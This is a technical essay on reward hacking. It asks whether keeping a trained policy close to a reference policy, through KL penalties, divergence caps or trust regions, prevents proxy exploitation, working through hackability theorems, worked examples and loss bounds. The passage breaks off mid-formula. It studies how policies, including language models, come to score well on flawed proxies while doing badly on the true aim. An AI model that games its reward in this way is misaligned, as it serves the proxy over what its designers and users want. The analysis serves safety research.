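# Does keeping a policy close to a reference policy limit proxy exploitation?

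## Background: proxy rewards, reference policies and ways of staying close

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Designers rarely have a reward function that captures everything they want, so they train on an approximation called a proxy reward. The program may then learn behaviour that scores well on the proxy but serves the designers badly. Researchers call this reward hacking or proxy exploitation.

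A common safeguard is to start from a policy that already behaves acceptably, called the reference policy, and keep the trained policy close to it, on the reasoning that a system that still behaves much like a trusted one cannot go very wrong. However, a 2022 theorem shows that any open set of policies, however small, contains two that the proxy and the designer's real aim rank in opposite order, except in a few degenerate cases. Whether staying close still helps depends on what "close" means and what the designer wants to prevent, and people are often vague about both.

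### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. A policy's return is the average total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less when there are many steps.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is 1 per room, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. These two policies are a misranked pair because the first has the higher proxy return and the second has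 the higher true return. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains such a pair. If the proxy rewarded cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic, there would be no misranked pair among the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans.

Real proxies are usually chosen more carefully than the attic rule. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to smooth the flow among human drivers. The aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which is a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts human ratings, AI judges' verdicts and automatic checks such as unit tests as proxies. A unit test looks objective, but it checks only the final output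 and not how the model produced it.

Much of the theory rests on one fact about returns. Take a policy π, and let F(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts for γ to the power t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. These are the policy's visit counts, also known as its occupancy measure. The return under a reward function R is then

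J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. To see why, take the total reward along a run, which is a sum over steps, and collect its terms by state and action instead: each pair contributes its reward times its number of visits. So return is linear in visit counts. If the visit counts of one policy lie halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

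Return is linear in visit counts but not always in action probabilities. If a policy must open two doors, one after the other, to reach a reward of 1, and it opens each with probability p, the undiscounted return is p². When a model gives one answer to one prompt, the visit counts are the answer probabilities, so return is linear in those probabilities too.

### Human feedback and the penalized objective

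The safeguard became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that turned models which merely continue text into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, sets it out in three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate good answers. The result of this supervised fine-tuning usually serves as the reference policy.
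2. People compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick.
3. The language model trains against the reward model's scores by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores under the assumption that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is an answer's score (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*). The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73 percent of the time. Fitting the model to comparisons does not guarantee sensible scores for kinds of answer that no one compared.

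Reward models can make errors even on ordinary answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also made the summary shorter, humans preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. A policy trained against such a model could increase its reward just by writing longer summaries.

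To hold the policy near its starting point, the researchers subtracted a penalty from every score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π₀ the reference policy. The fraction is the probability ratio. If the new policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference does, that answer loses 2.3β points. Averaging over the new policy's own answers turns the log term into the KL divergence, which the next part defines, and the goal of training becomes to maximize

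proxy return − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had used the same penalty a year earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, for three reasons. It kept the answers varied and, in their experiments on writing style, kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. It also kept the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid, which is the reason that matters for proxy exploitation.

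The coefficient β determines how heavily divergence is penalized but does not fix how far the policy moves from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β, by at most 2 percent per update, until the policy settled at the target. This is close to capping the divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the capped form as maximizing the proxy return subject to a KL divergence of at most ε.

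Every penalty on divergence corresponds to some cap on it. If a policy maximizes the penalized objective and has a divergence of k, it also has the highest proxy return of any policy with a divergence of k or less. A policy with a higher return and no more divergence would have scored higher on the penalized objective. Under both the penalty and the cap, the target is still the flawed proxy, so the 2026 paper treats KL control as "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a proxy can do.

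### Three measures of distance

Fix a prompt, and write π(y) and π₀(y) for the probabilities that the new policy and the reference give to answer y. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |π(y) − π₀(y)|.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of answers. It ranges from 0 to 1.

The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

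the average log of the probability ratio, taken over the new policy's answers. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Engineers estimate it by sampling answers from the new policy, scoring them under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities. It is not symmetric: swapping the two policies gives a different number. If the new policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference never gives, the KL divergence is infinite, so a finite cap rules such answers out entirely.

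The chi-squared divergence drops the logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

This is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus one. Huang and colleagues call the average ratio the coverage coefficient and use it to measure how well data from the reference policy cover what the new policy does.

Total variation distance, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence differ greatly in their sensitivity to rare answers. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer once in a million times and the new policy gives it once in a hundred, with the probabilities of all other answers scaled down to compensate. The total variation distance is then about 0.01, the KL divergence about 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence about 100.

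The KL divergence is at most log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of KL/2. A small chi-squared divergence therefore implies a small KL divergence, which implies a small total variation distance. The example shows that neither implication holds in reverse with comparable strength.

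When a policy acts over many steps, one can compare its action probabilities in each state with those of the reference policy, or compare how often the two policies visit each state. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this choice very important because a small change in actions can lead to very different states.

### Four kinds of closeness

The 2022 theorem uses the weakest sense of closeness, which is membership of an open set. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, all valid policies with sufficiently similar probabilities are also in the set. For example, if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the policies within a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats from it form an open set. But an open set need not be near a reference policy, and its definition doesn't involve rewards or training.

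A cap or penalty on divergence from a fixed reference is more specific, because it requires choosing a reference policy and a measure of distance from it, and the reference stays the same throughout training. People usually mean this kind of constraint when they say that closeness protects against proxy exploitation.

A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from the previous one. PPO does something similar by clipping, which removes the incentive to push probability ratios beyond a set range within an update. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes clipping as a way to limit update size. The limit is measured from the policy just before each update, so many small updates can add up to a large change from the starting policy.

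The formula alone may not show which kind of closeness a penalty enforces. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, has a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. In that paper's controlled experiments, which train from scratch and so have no reference model, the same term penalizes distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of samples. Without it, training collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Stability is a good reason to include the term, but it would be a reason even if the reward were perfect.

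Early stopping limits how long a policy trains but doesn't specify how far it can move from the reference policy. The distance it moves in a thousand updates depends on the size of the updates and on whether they all point in the same direction. A designer can also stop training when the measured divergence reaches a budget, which combines a time limit with a cap on divergence.

Practice has been shifting between these ways of staying close. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty towards a reference policy and instead restrict drift from the policy that generated the training samples. Lambert explains this partly by the tendency of models that use tools over many turns to become unstable through such drift, and partly by automatic checks being much less prone to over-optimization than reward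 models. Engineers call this limit on drift a trust region, and it does not tie the model to its starting point.

### Three questions about harm

Once a designer has chosen one of these limits, we can ask whether the set of policies it allows contains any misranked pair, whether the policy that training actually selects has a lower true return than the reference, and, if so, how much lower. Arguments about closeness often shift between these questions, but answering one does not always settle the others.

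The cleaning robot shows this. The proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic has a misranked pair, so the answer to the existence question is yes. If the reference policy is a robot that cleans nothing, training on this proxy sends it to the attic and raises its true return from 0 to at least 1. The owner is better off even though the misranked pair still exists. If the reference robot instead cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, training could lead it to add the attic, which raises its true return from 2 to 3, or to clean only the attic, which lowers it to 1. The proxy scores these outcomes the same, so which one occurs depends on the training run.

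Skalse and colleagues address whether hacking is possible. They state that their definition makes no assumption about the path that optimization takes, and they leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the reference policy, so it occurs only when optimizing the proxy leaves the true return below that of the reference policy. Proving that a proxy is hackable under the first definition therefore does not establish that hacking occurs under the second.

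The size of the loss also depends on the scale of the true reward, because divergences compare the probabilities of answers without considering their value. Raising the frequency of a feeble joke from one answer in a million to one in a thousand moves a policy as far from the reference as doing the same for lethal medical advice.

### A prompt with three answers

In a simple numerical example, a user asks a language model for a summary, and the model can give three answers. The plain answer is correct but thin. The good answer is what the user wanted. The exploit is long, confident and full of invented detail, and the reward model gives it a high score.

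| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 5 | −10 |

With one prompt and one step, a return is the average reward weighted by the answer probabilities. The reference policy has a proxy return of 0.499 × 1 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.504 and a true return of 0.499 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.489.

The proxy and the true reward agree exactly on the plain answer and the good answer, which together make up 999 of every 1,000 answers from the reference policy. A designer who checked the proxy by reading 100 of the policy's answers would have about a 90 percent chance of not seeing the exploit.

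## Why every open set of policies contains a misranked pair

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues uses three definitions, each relative to an environment and a set of policies. In these definitions, R₁ and R₂ are reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂.

- They are hackable on the set if it contains a misranked pair, that is, policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise they are unhackable.
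- They are equivalent on the set if they rank all its policies in the same order, ties included.
- A reward function is trivial on the set if every policy in the set has the same return under it.

Theorem 1 shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are also equivalent on it. The set therefore contains a misranked pair unless the proxy and the true reward rank all its policies the same way, or at least one of them values them all equally. In those two cases, no pair can be misranked. The theorem assumes finitely many states, finitely many actions (at least two) and that every state is reachable, but makes no other assumptions about where actions lead.

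Equivalence is a strict condition. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the only changes to a reward function that preserve the ranking of all policies. One is to multiply it by a positive number. Another, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a run, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The last is to change how the reward depends on the next state while keeping each action's expected reward the same. A labeler's mistake or a forgotten side effect will almost never change the reward in one of these ways. For a single prompt, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward exactly when the true reward equals a · proxy + b, with a > 0.

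### From action probabilities to visit counts

Return is always linear in visit counts but not in action probabilities, so the proof works with visit counts. This requires checking that an open set of policies maps to an open set of visit counts, not to a set of lower dimension.

A policy over |S| states and |A| actions has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Visit counts have |S||A| entries, but the visits to each state must equal its chance of being the starting state plus the discounted flow into it. This is one constraint per state, so visit counts also have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

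Nor do two policies in an open set ever share the same visit counts. Write w(s) for the discounted number of visits to state s, so that

F(s, a) = w(s) · π(a|s).

Every policy in an open set gives every action some probability, since otherwise a slight change could make a probability negative. Each policy therefore reaches every state, so w(s) is positive and dividing F(s, a) by w(s) recovers the policy. This makes the map from policies to visit counts one-to-one. The map is also continuous, and the two spaces have the same dimension, so it sends open sets to open sets by the invariance of domain theorem, a standard result in topology. If we move the visit counts of any policy in the set a short enough distance in any direction the constraints allow, the result is therefore still the visit counts of a policy in the set.

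This step takes work because the policies are stationary, meaning they choose actions based on the current state alone. A policy with memory could toss a coin at the start and follow one of two plans throughout, so its expected visit counts would be the average of the two plans' counts. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent in a hallway tosses a coin once between "always go left" and "always go right" and ends up at one end or the other. If the agent mixes the action probabilities instead, it chooses afresh at every step and wanders.

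### A direction that raises one return and lowers the other

If visit counts move by a vector v, the two returns change by R₁ · v and R₂ · v. Only the part of a reward vector that lies along the allowed directions matters here, so let u₁ and u₂ be those parts of R₁ and R₂. If u₁ is zero, R₁ is trivial. Suppose neither is zero, let θ be the angle between them, and take

v = u₁/|u₁| − u₂/|u₂|.

Multiplying out gives

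u₁ · v = |u₁| (1 − cos θ) and u₂ · v = −|u₂| (1 − cos θ).

Unless θ is zero, J₁ rises along v and J₂ falls. A small enough step along v from any policy in the open set ends at another policy in the set, and the two policies are a misranked pair. If θ is zero, u₂ is a positive multiple of u₁, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion slightly differently, by showing that the surfaces of equal return for the two rewards must coincide if no misranked pair exists. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle θ to measure how much two reward functions differ.

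The argument works for an open set of any size. A smaller set requires a shorter step in the same direction. Both returns are linear, so each has the same slope everywhere. If moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other at any point, it also does so right next to the reference policy.

In the three-answer example, visit counts are answer probabilities, and the allowed directions are those whose entries add up to zero. Moving probability t from the plain answer to the exploit raises the proxy return by 5t and lowers the true return by 10t. This holds for any positive t up to 0.5, the plain answer's entire probability, including values as small as one in a billion.

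Subtracting each reward's average over the three answers leaves (−2, −1, 3) for the proxy and (3, 4, −7) for the true reward. The angle between these vectors is about 164 degrees, so the two rewards point in nearly opposite directions, even though they disagree only about the exploit, which the reference policy rarely gives. The angle does not depend on how often any policy gives each answer.

A much better proxy is still hackable in the same sense. Suppose the reward model scored the exploit at −9, close to the correct −10, which makes the angle about half a degree. Now suppose the policy moves 10.5t of probability away from the plain answer, with 9.5t going to the good answer and t to the exploit. The proxy return rises by 9.5t − 9t = 0.5t, while the true return falls by 10t − 9.5t = 0.5t.

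### Divergence caps and answers the reference never gives

The theorem applies to any cap on KL divergence from a reference policy that gives every action some probability. The divergence is zero at the reference and changes continuously around it, so the set of policies within the cap contains an open set.

In the example, even a very small cap on KL divergence allows a misranked pair. Moving probability t from the plain answer to the exploit produces a chi-squared divergence of t²/0.5 + t²/0.001 = 1002t², and the KL divergence is smaller than that. A cap of k nats therefore allows any t up to √(k/1002). For example, a cap of one millionth of a nat allows t = 0.00003.

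The same reasoning covers caps on total variation distance, chi-squared divergence and probability ratios. If the cap allows any deviation from the reference policy, tightening it or switching to another of these measures still leaves at least one misranked pair. Language models satisfy the condition on the reference because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never outputs exactly zero.

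But if the reference policy gives some actions zero probability, both a finite KL cap and a KL penalty rule those actions out. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, states that the policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each output its reference probability times exp(proxy reward / β), divided by a constant. An output with zero reference probability therefore keeps zero probability, however high its proxy reward.

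The remaining policies form a flat slice of the policy space that contains no open subset, so Theorem 1 does not apply directly. But one can delete the missing actions and apply it to the smaller environment. If the reference never gives the exploit, only the plain and good answers remain. The two rewards rank these the same way, so no finite KL cap admits a misranked pair. If the reference instead never gives the plain answer, the good answer and the exploit remain, and the rewards rank them in opposite order. Excluding answers helps when it removes the ones on which the rewards disagree. The exclusion must also be complete, because if the reference gives the exploit even once in a trillion answers, the allowed policies again contain an open set. A cap on total variation distance excludes no answers, since a policy can move probability t to an answer the reference never gives at a distance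 of only t.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization. A KL cap around an ordinary language model limits the set but leaves misranked pairs in it. Any protection the cap offers comes from keeping the losses in true reward small or from affecting which policies training reaches.

### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

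Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still applies under two restrictions meant to exclude policies that no competent training run would produce. The first keeps only policies whose return is within ε of the best achievable, on the grounds that a good algorithm will get at least that close. The second keeps only policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, on the grounds that trained policies usually favor one action strongly. For any ε above 0 and any δ below 1, both sets contain open subsets, so the theorem applies to them.

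To see this for near-optimal policies, take the best policy and make it act at random on a tiny fraction of steps. Its return barely drops, so it stays within ε of the best, as do all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The same argument works for near-deterministic policies if we start from a deterministic policy.

In the three-answer example, the highest possible proxy return is 5, from always giving the exploit. A policy that gives the exploit 99 percent of the time and the plain answer otherwise has a proxy return of 4.95 and a true return of −9.9. At 98.5 percent, the proxy return is 4.925 and the true return is −9.85. Both policies are within 0.1 of the maximum proxy return, but they are misranked because the first has the higher proxy return and the lower true return. Requiring a high proxy return therefore doesn't prevent misranking, and in this example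 it leaves only policies with very low true returns.

### A proof that does not need linear returns

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general theorem, starting from a different problem. A world model is a learned simulator of how an environment responds to actions. A policy trained in an inaccurate world model may do well in simulation and badly in reality, even if the reward function is perfect. By analogy with hackable rewards, the paper calls two simulators exploitable if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under them.

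The proof by visit counts does not carry over, because the same policy now has different visit counts in each simulator. The 2026 proof works with action probabilities directly and uses the fact that return is a rational function of them, that is, one polynomial divided by another. For instance, suppose that at each step a policy opens a door with probability p, for a reward of 1 that ends the run, and otherwise waits. Its return is

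p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

In general, the return comes from solving a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the action probabilities, so it is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities.

The gradient of a return at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the return fastest. If the gradients of two returns point in different directions at some policy in the open set, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair. The other case, which takes up most of the proof, is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. Because returns are rational functions, this relation cannot hold on an open set and fail elsewhere. The two returns therefore rise and fall together over the whole policy space, and their rankings are equivalent.

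Any two non-trivial, non-equivalent returns have a misranked pair on any set of policies that contains an open subset. The 2022 theorem is the special case of this result in which the simulator is right and only the reward is wrong. Linearity makes the 2022 proof short, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A designer who trains a policy in simulation therefore faces the same problem from errors in the simulator as well as errors in the reward.

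### Sets that escape the theorem

A finite set of policies contains no open set, so the result for open sets does not apply to it. By Theorem 2 in the 2022 paper, for any reward function and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit-count vectors, there is another non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually turning the reward vector until it points the opposite way, which eventually reverses every strict ranking. Since there are only finitely many policies, there is a first moment at which some ranking changes, and at that moment the two policies involved are tied. The reward vector at that moment is the one required.

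Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem also requires that the visit counts not all lie on a single line. Suppose the set consists of the reference policy from the three-answer example and two versions of it, with t = 0.1 and t = 0.2 moved from the plain answer to the exploit. How a reward function ranks these three policies depends only on the exploit's reward minus the plain answer's. If this difference has the same sign under two rewards, they are equivalent. If it has opposite signs, they are hackable, and if it is zero under one of them, that reward is trivial. These are the only cases, because a reward that ties any two of the policies ties all three. The same goes for any set of two policies. The correction is minor, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that it doesn't affect the main conclusions of the 2022 paper.

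In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom has no misranked pair among the fixed plans, but it becomes hackable once the robot can randomize. A robot that cleans only the attic, on four days out of ten, has a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 0.4. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true return. Language models normally sample their answers at random, so they are not limited to fixed plans either.

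Designers may still care about a finite set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the 2022 definition particularly strict and applies it to only two policies, the reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy. It proves that its proxy is not hackable on this set. With only these two policies, a proxy is hackable only if training on it leaves the designer worse off than before.

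An infinite set without an open subset may or may not contain a misranked pair. Under the example's rewards, the set of all mixtures of the plain and the good answer contains none, while any two different mixtures of the plain answer and the exploit are misranked. Skalse and colleagues give one example of each kind and say their account of such sets is incomplete.

This gap matters because the policies a neural network can express may well be a set of this kind. A language model's output layer turns D internal numbers into one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) explains that the table of scores over all contexts therefore has rank at most D, which is usually far smaller than V. In the models trained for the paper, D was at most 4,096 and V was 49,152. Almost any small change to the table's individual entries would push its rank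 above D, so the expressible policies contain no open set. Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. The models had about 2 billion parameters, while a vocabulary of that size allows about 2.4 billion two-token contexts, each with 49,151 free probabilities.

Read literally, Theorem 1 does not apply to the policies of a real language model, but the gradient argument still works with the network's weights in place of the action probabilities. If, at some setting of the weights, the gradients of the proxy return and the true return are both nonzero and do not point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the weights raises one return and lowers the other. Two adjustable weights are enough for this, and the gradients are very unlikely to line up exactly across billions of them. Low rank also does not stop a model from favoring a particular answer. Godey and Artzi prove that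 with D of 2 or more, a model can give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. However, the guarantee no longer covers every case, because one could build a network whose weights only shift probability between the plain and the good answer, and it would have no misranked pair.

Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions. This matters less for text, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow a huge but finite number of prompts and answers. Neither theorem covers a robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave to future work both continuous settings and those in which the policy sees only part of the state.

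### Hackable does not mean hacked

The definition treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, which Skalse and colleagues regard as the main problem with its strictness. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return is enough to make a proxy hackable. In their example, a robot learns to wash dishes, but one of its possible policies may solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. The proxy ranks that policy below ordinary dishwashing, so the two are a misranked pair, but training would do harm through this pair only if the robot started out solving climate change.

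Considering only changes that raise the proxy return does not remove the symmetry, because in any misranked pair, moving from the policy with the lower proxy return to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The pair matters only if training would start near the better policy and move to the worse one, but the definition does not include a starting point. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only pairs whose true returns differ by more than some threshold, or weighting pairs by how likely they are to come up in training. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition on the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy.

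The definition is also lenient in that it counts only strict disagreements. A constant proxy is therefore unhackable with respect to any true reward, even though a policy trained on it could drift from the best behavior to the worst with no change in proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and experiments support them. Karwowski and colleagues sampled many small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, along with random pairs of reward functions. They treated one function in each pair as the true reward and made proxies by blending it with the other in varying proportions. Such blends rarely rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so the theorem implies that nearly all of these proxies are hackable. But as the researchers increased the pressure to maximize the proxy, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent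 of the experiments.

Some misrankings help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient training, which includes methods such as PPO, on a single prompt. How fast an answer gains probability depends on how likely it already is, so a common but mediocre answer can gain probability and delay progress towards a rare, excellent one for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that scores the mediocre answer too low misranks it against worse answers but avoids this delay, and the true return can rise faster than it would in training on the true reward.

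The same analysis shows that wrong scores on answers that are very unlikely under the initial policy have almost no effect early in training. If those answers are rare enough, the policy trained on the proxy stays within a chosen total variation distance of the policy that training on the true reward would have produced. But the initial probability they can have under this guarantee shrinks exponentially as training goes on, so an exploit that is harmless early in a run may cause harm later.

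## How large the loss can be, and whether optimization finds it

Theorem 1 depends only on which of two returns is higher, not on how much higher. Multiplying the true reward by a million would multiply every loss by a million, but the same pairs of policies would be misranked. A proxy that causes a negligible loss and one that causes a total loss are therefore equally hackable. To estimate the harm, we also need to know the largest loss possible within the allowed set of policies and which policy in that set training selects.

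### The loss shrinks with the set of policies

Take all policies whose visit counts lie within a distance ρ of the reference policy's, measured in a straight line. Let F and F′ be the visit counts of two such policies, π and π′, and let u be the part of the true reward vector that lies along the allowed directions. Then

J(π) − J(π′) = u · (F − F′).

A dot product is never more than the product of the two lengths, and two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart. Therefore

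|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ 2ρ|u|.

If one of the policies is the reference, at the center of the ball, the limit is ρ|u|. The bound holds for every pair of policies in the ball, regardless of the proxy or how training proceeds, and halving the radius halves the largest possible loss.

In the three-answer example, u is (3, 4, −7) and its length is about 8.6. With ρ = 0.001, the true returns of any two policies in the ball differ by at most 0.0172. Two policies at opposite ends of the ball reach this limit, one giving the exploit about 0.02 percent of the time and the other about 0.18 percent. The policy that gives it more often has a proxy return 0.0072 higher and a true return 0.0172 lower. The proxy misranks the pair, as Theorem 1 requires, but the loss is only 3.5 percent of the reference policy's true return.

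The bound is only as accurate as the designer's estimate of |u|. If the exploit were worth −10,000 instead of −10, |u| would be about 8,165 and the same tiny ball would allow a loss of 16.

The ball also limits visit counts rather than action probabilities, and over many steps a small change in action probabilities can cause a large change in visit counts. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a room, with γ = 0.99. If it never leaves, its return is 100. If it has a 1 percent chance of leaving for good at each step, its return is about 50.

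The possible loss also shrinks as the proxy improves. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. They prove that if π′ has at least as high a proxy return as π, then moving from π to π′ lowers the true return by at most a constant times the product of the distance and the full range of the true return. They also prove that for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times that product. The worst-case loss, as a fraction of the range, is therefore small exactly when the distance is small.

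The *STARC* bound covers all policies, not only those close to a reference. In the three-answer example, the original proxy ranks "always give the exploit" above "always give the good answer". Switching from the good answer to the exploit loses 11, the entire range of the true return. If the reward model scored the exploit at −9, no misranked pair of policies would lose more than 0.1. The worst case would be moving from always giving the plain answer to giving the good answer 90 percent of the time and the exploit 10 percent of the time.

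The distance is hard to compute in practice because it depends on the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested their distances on 49,152 pairs of known reward functions in small random environments. One standard version of the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimizing the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for an older measure called EPIC. For a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and their estimate was 0.90 for two reward functions whose actual distance is zero.

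### Counting only large disagreements

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance ε to the definition of exploitability. Two simulators are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies π and π′, π outperforms π′ by more than ε in one simulator and π′ outperforms π by more than ε in the other. Setting ε to zero gives the original definition.

Unlike the original, the relaxed definition allows a positive result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two simulators' predictions of the next state. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. The simulators are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as h is at most the safe horizon

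H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

For example, with δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A stricter rule that is easier to remember is that h should be below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here.

The proof first bounds how much the two simulators can disagree about a single policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the two returns differ by at most

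B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Suppose some pair is ε-exploitable. Adding the two inequalities in the definition shows that the simulators' disagreements about π and π′ sum to more than 2ε. Each disagreement is at most B, so B must exceed ε. Therefore, no pair is ε-exploitable when B is ε or less, and solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

The bound grows quickly with the horizon. With δ = 0.01, B is 1 when h is 11 and about 50 when h is 100, where the maximum return is 100. The room example reaches this limit. If the agent stays forever in one simulator and is thrown out with a probability of 1 percent per step in the other, the predicted returns are 100 and about 50. The older form of the lemma gave a limit of 99 because it counted the full error again at every step, even in runs that had already gone wrong.

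The safe-horizon theorem covers errors in a transition model and assumes that the reward function is correct, so it does not limit the harm from a flawed proxy. But if the proxy differs from the true reward by at most e for every state and action, any policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most e · h. Lobel and Parr's theorem also allows for reward errors and reduces to this bound when the transitions are exact. By the same addition as before, the two rewards cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with a gap of more than e · h under each, so the safe horizon for reward errors would be ε/e.

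In practice, this counterpart is hard to use because e must cover every answer, including those that no labeler has ever compared. In the three-answer example, the proxy is wrong only about the exploit, but e is 15, which is more than the whole range of the true return. A more useful counterpart would weight the error on each answer by how often the allowed policies give that answer. If no policy in the set gives the exploit with probability above q, each policy's proxy return and true return differ by at most 15q. A designer would therefore need a limit on how often the allowed policies can give answers that the proxy scores incorrectly.

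The relaxed definition also misses some pairs that matter, because it requires both disagreements to exceed ε. If the exploit is worth −10,000, moving 0.1 percent of probability from the plain answer to the exploit raises the proxy return by 0.005 and lowers the true return by 10. At ε = 0.01 this pair doesn't count, even though optimizing the proxy would favor the move. The bound on single policies covers this case too. If every policy's proxy and true returns differ by at most B, a move that does not lower the proxy return can lower the true return by at most 2B. Lobel and Parr use the same step to bound the loss from deploying a policy that is optimal in the wrong simulator.

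### What an exact optimizer selects

These bounds hold for whichever policy training selects, so they have to allow for the worst one. For a single prompt and a KL penalty, we can work out the selected policy exactly. Write p(y) for the proxy reward of answer y, t(y) for its true reward and λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. In this notation, the optimum given in *GARDO* is

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ p(y)) / Z,

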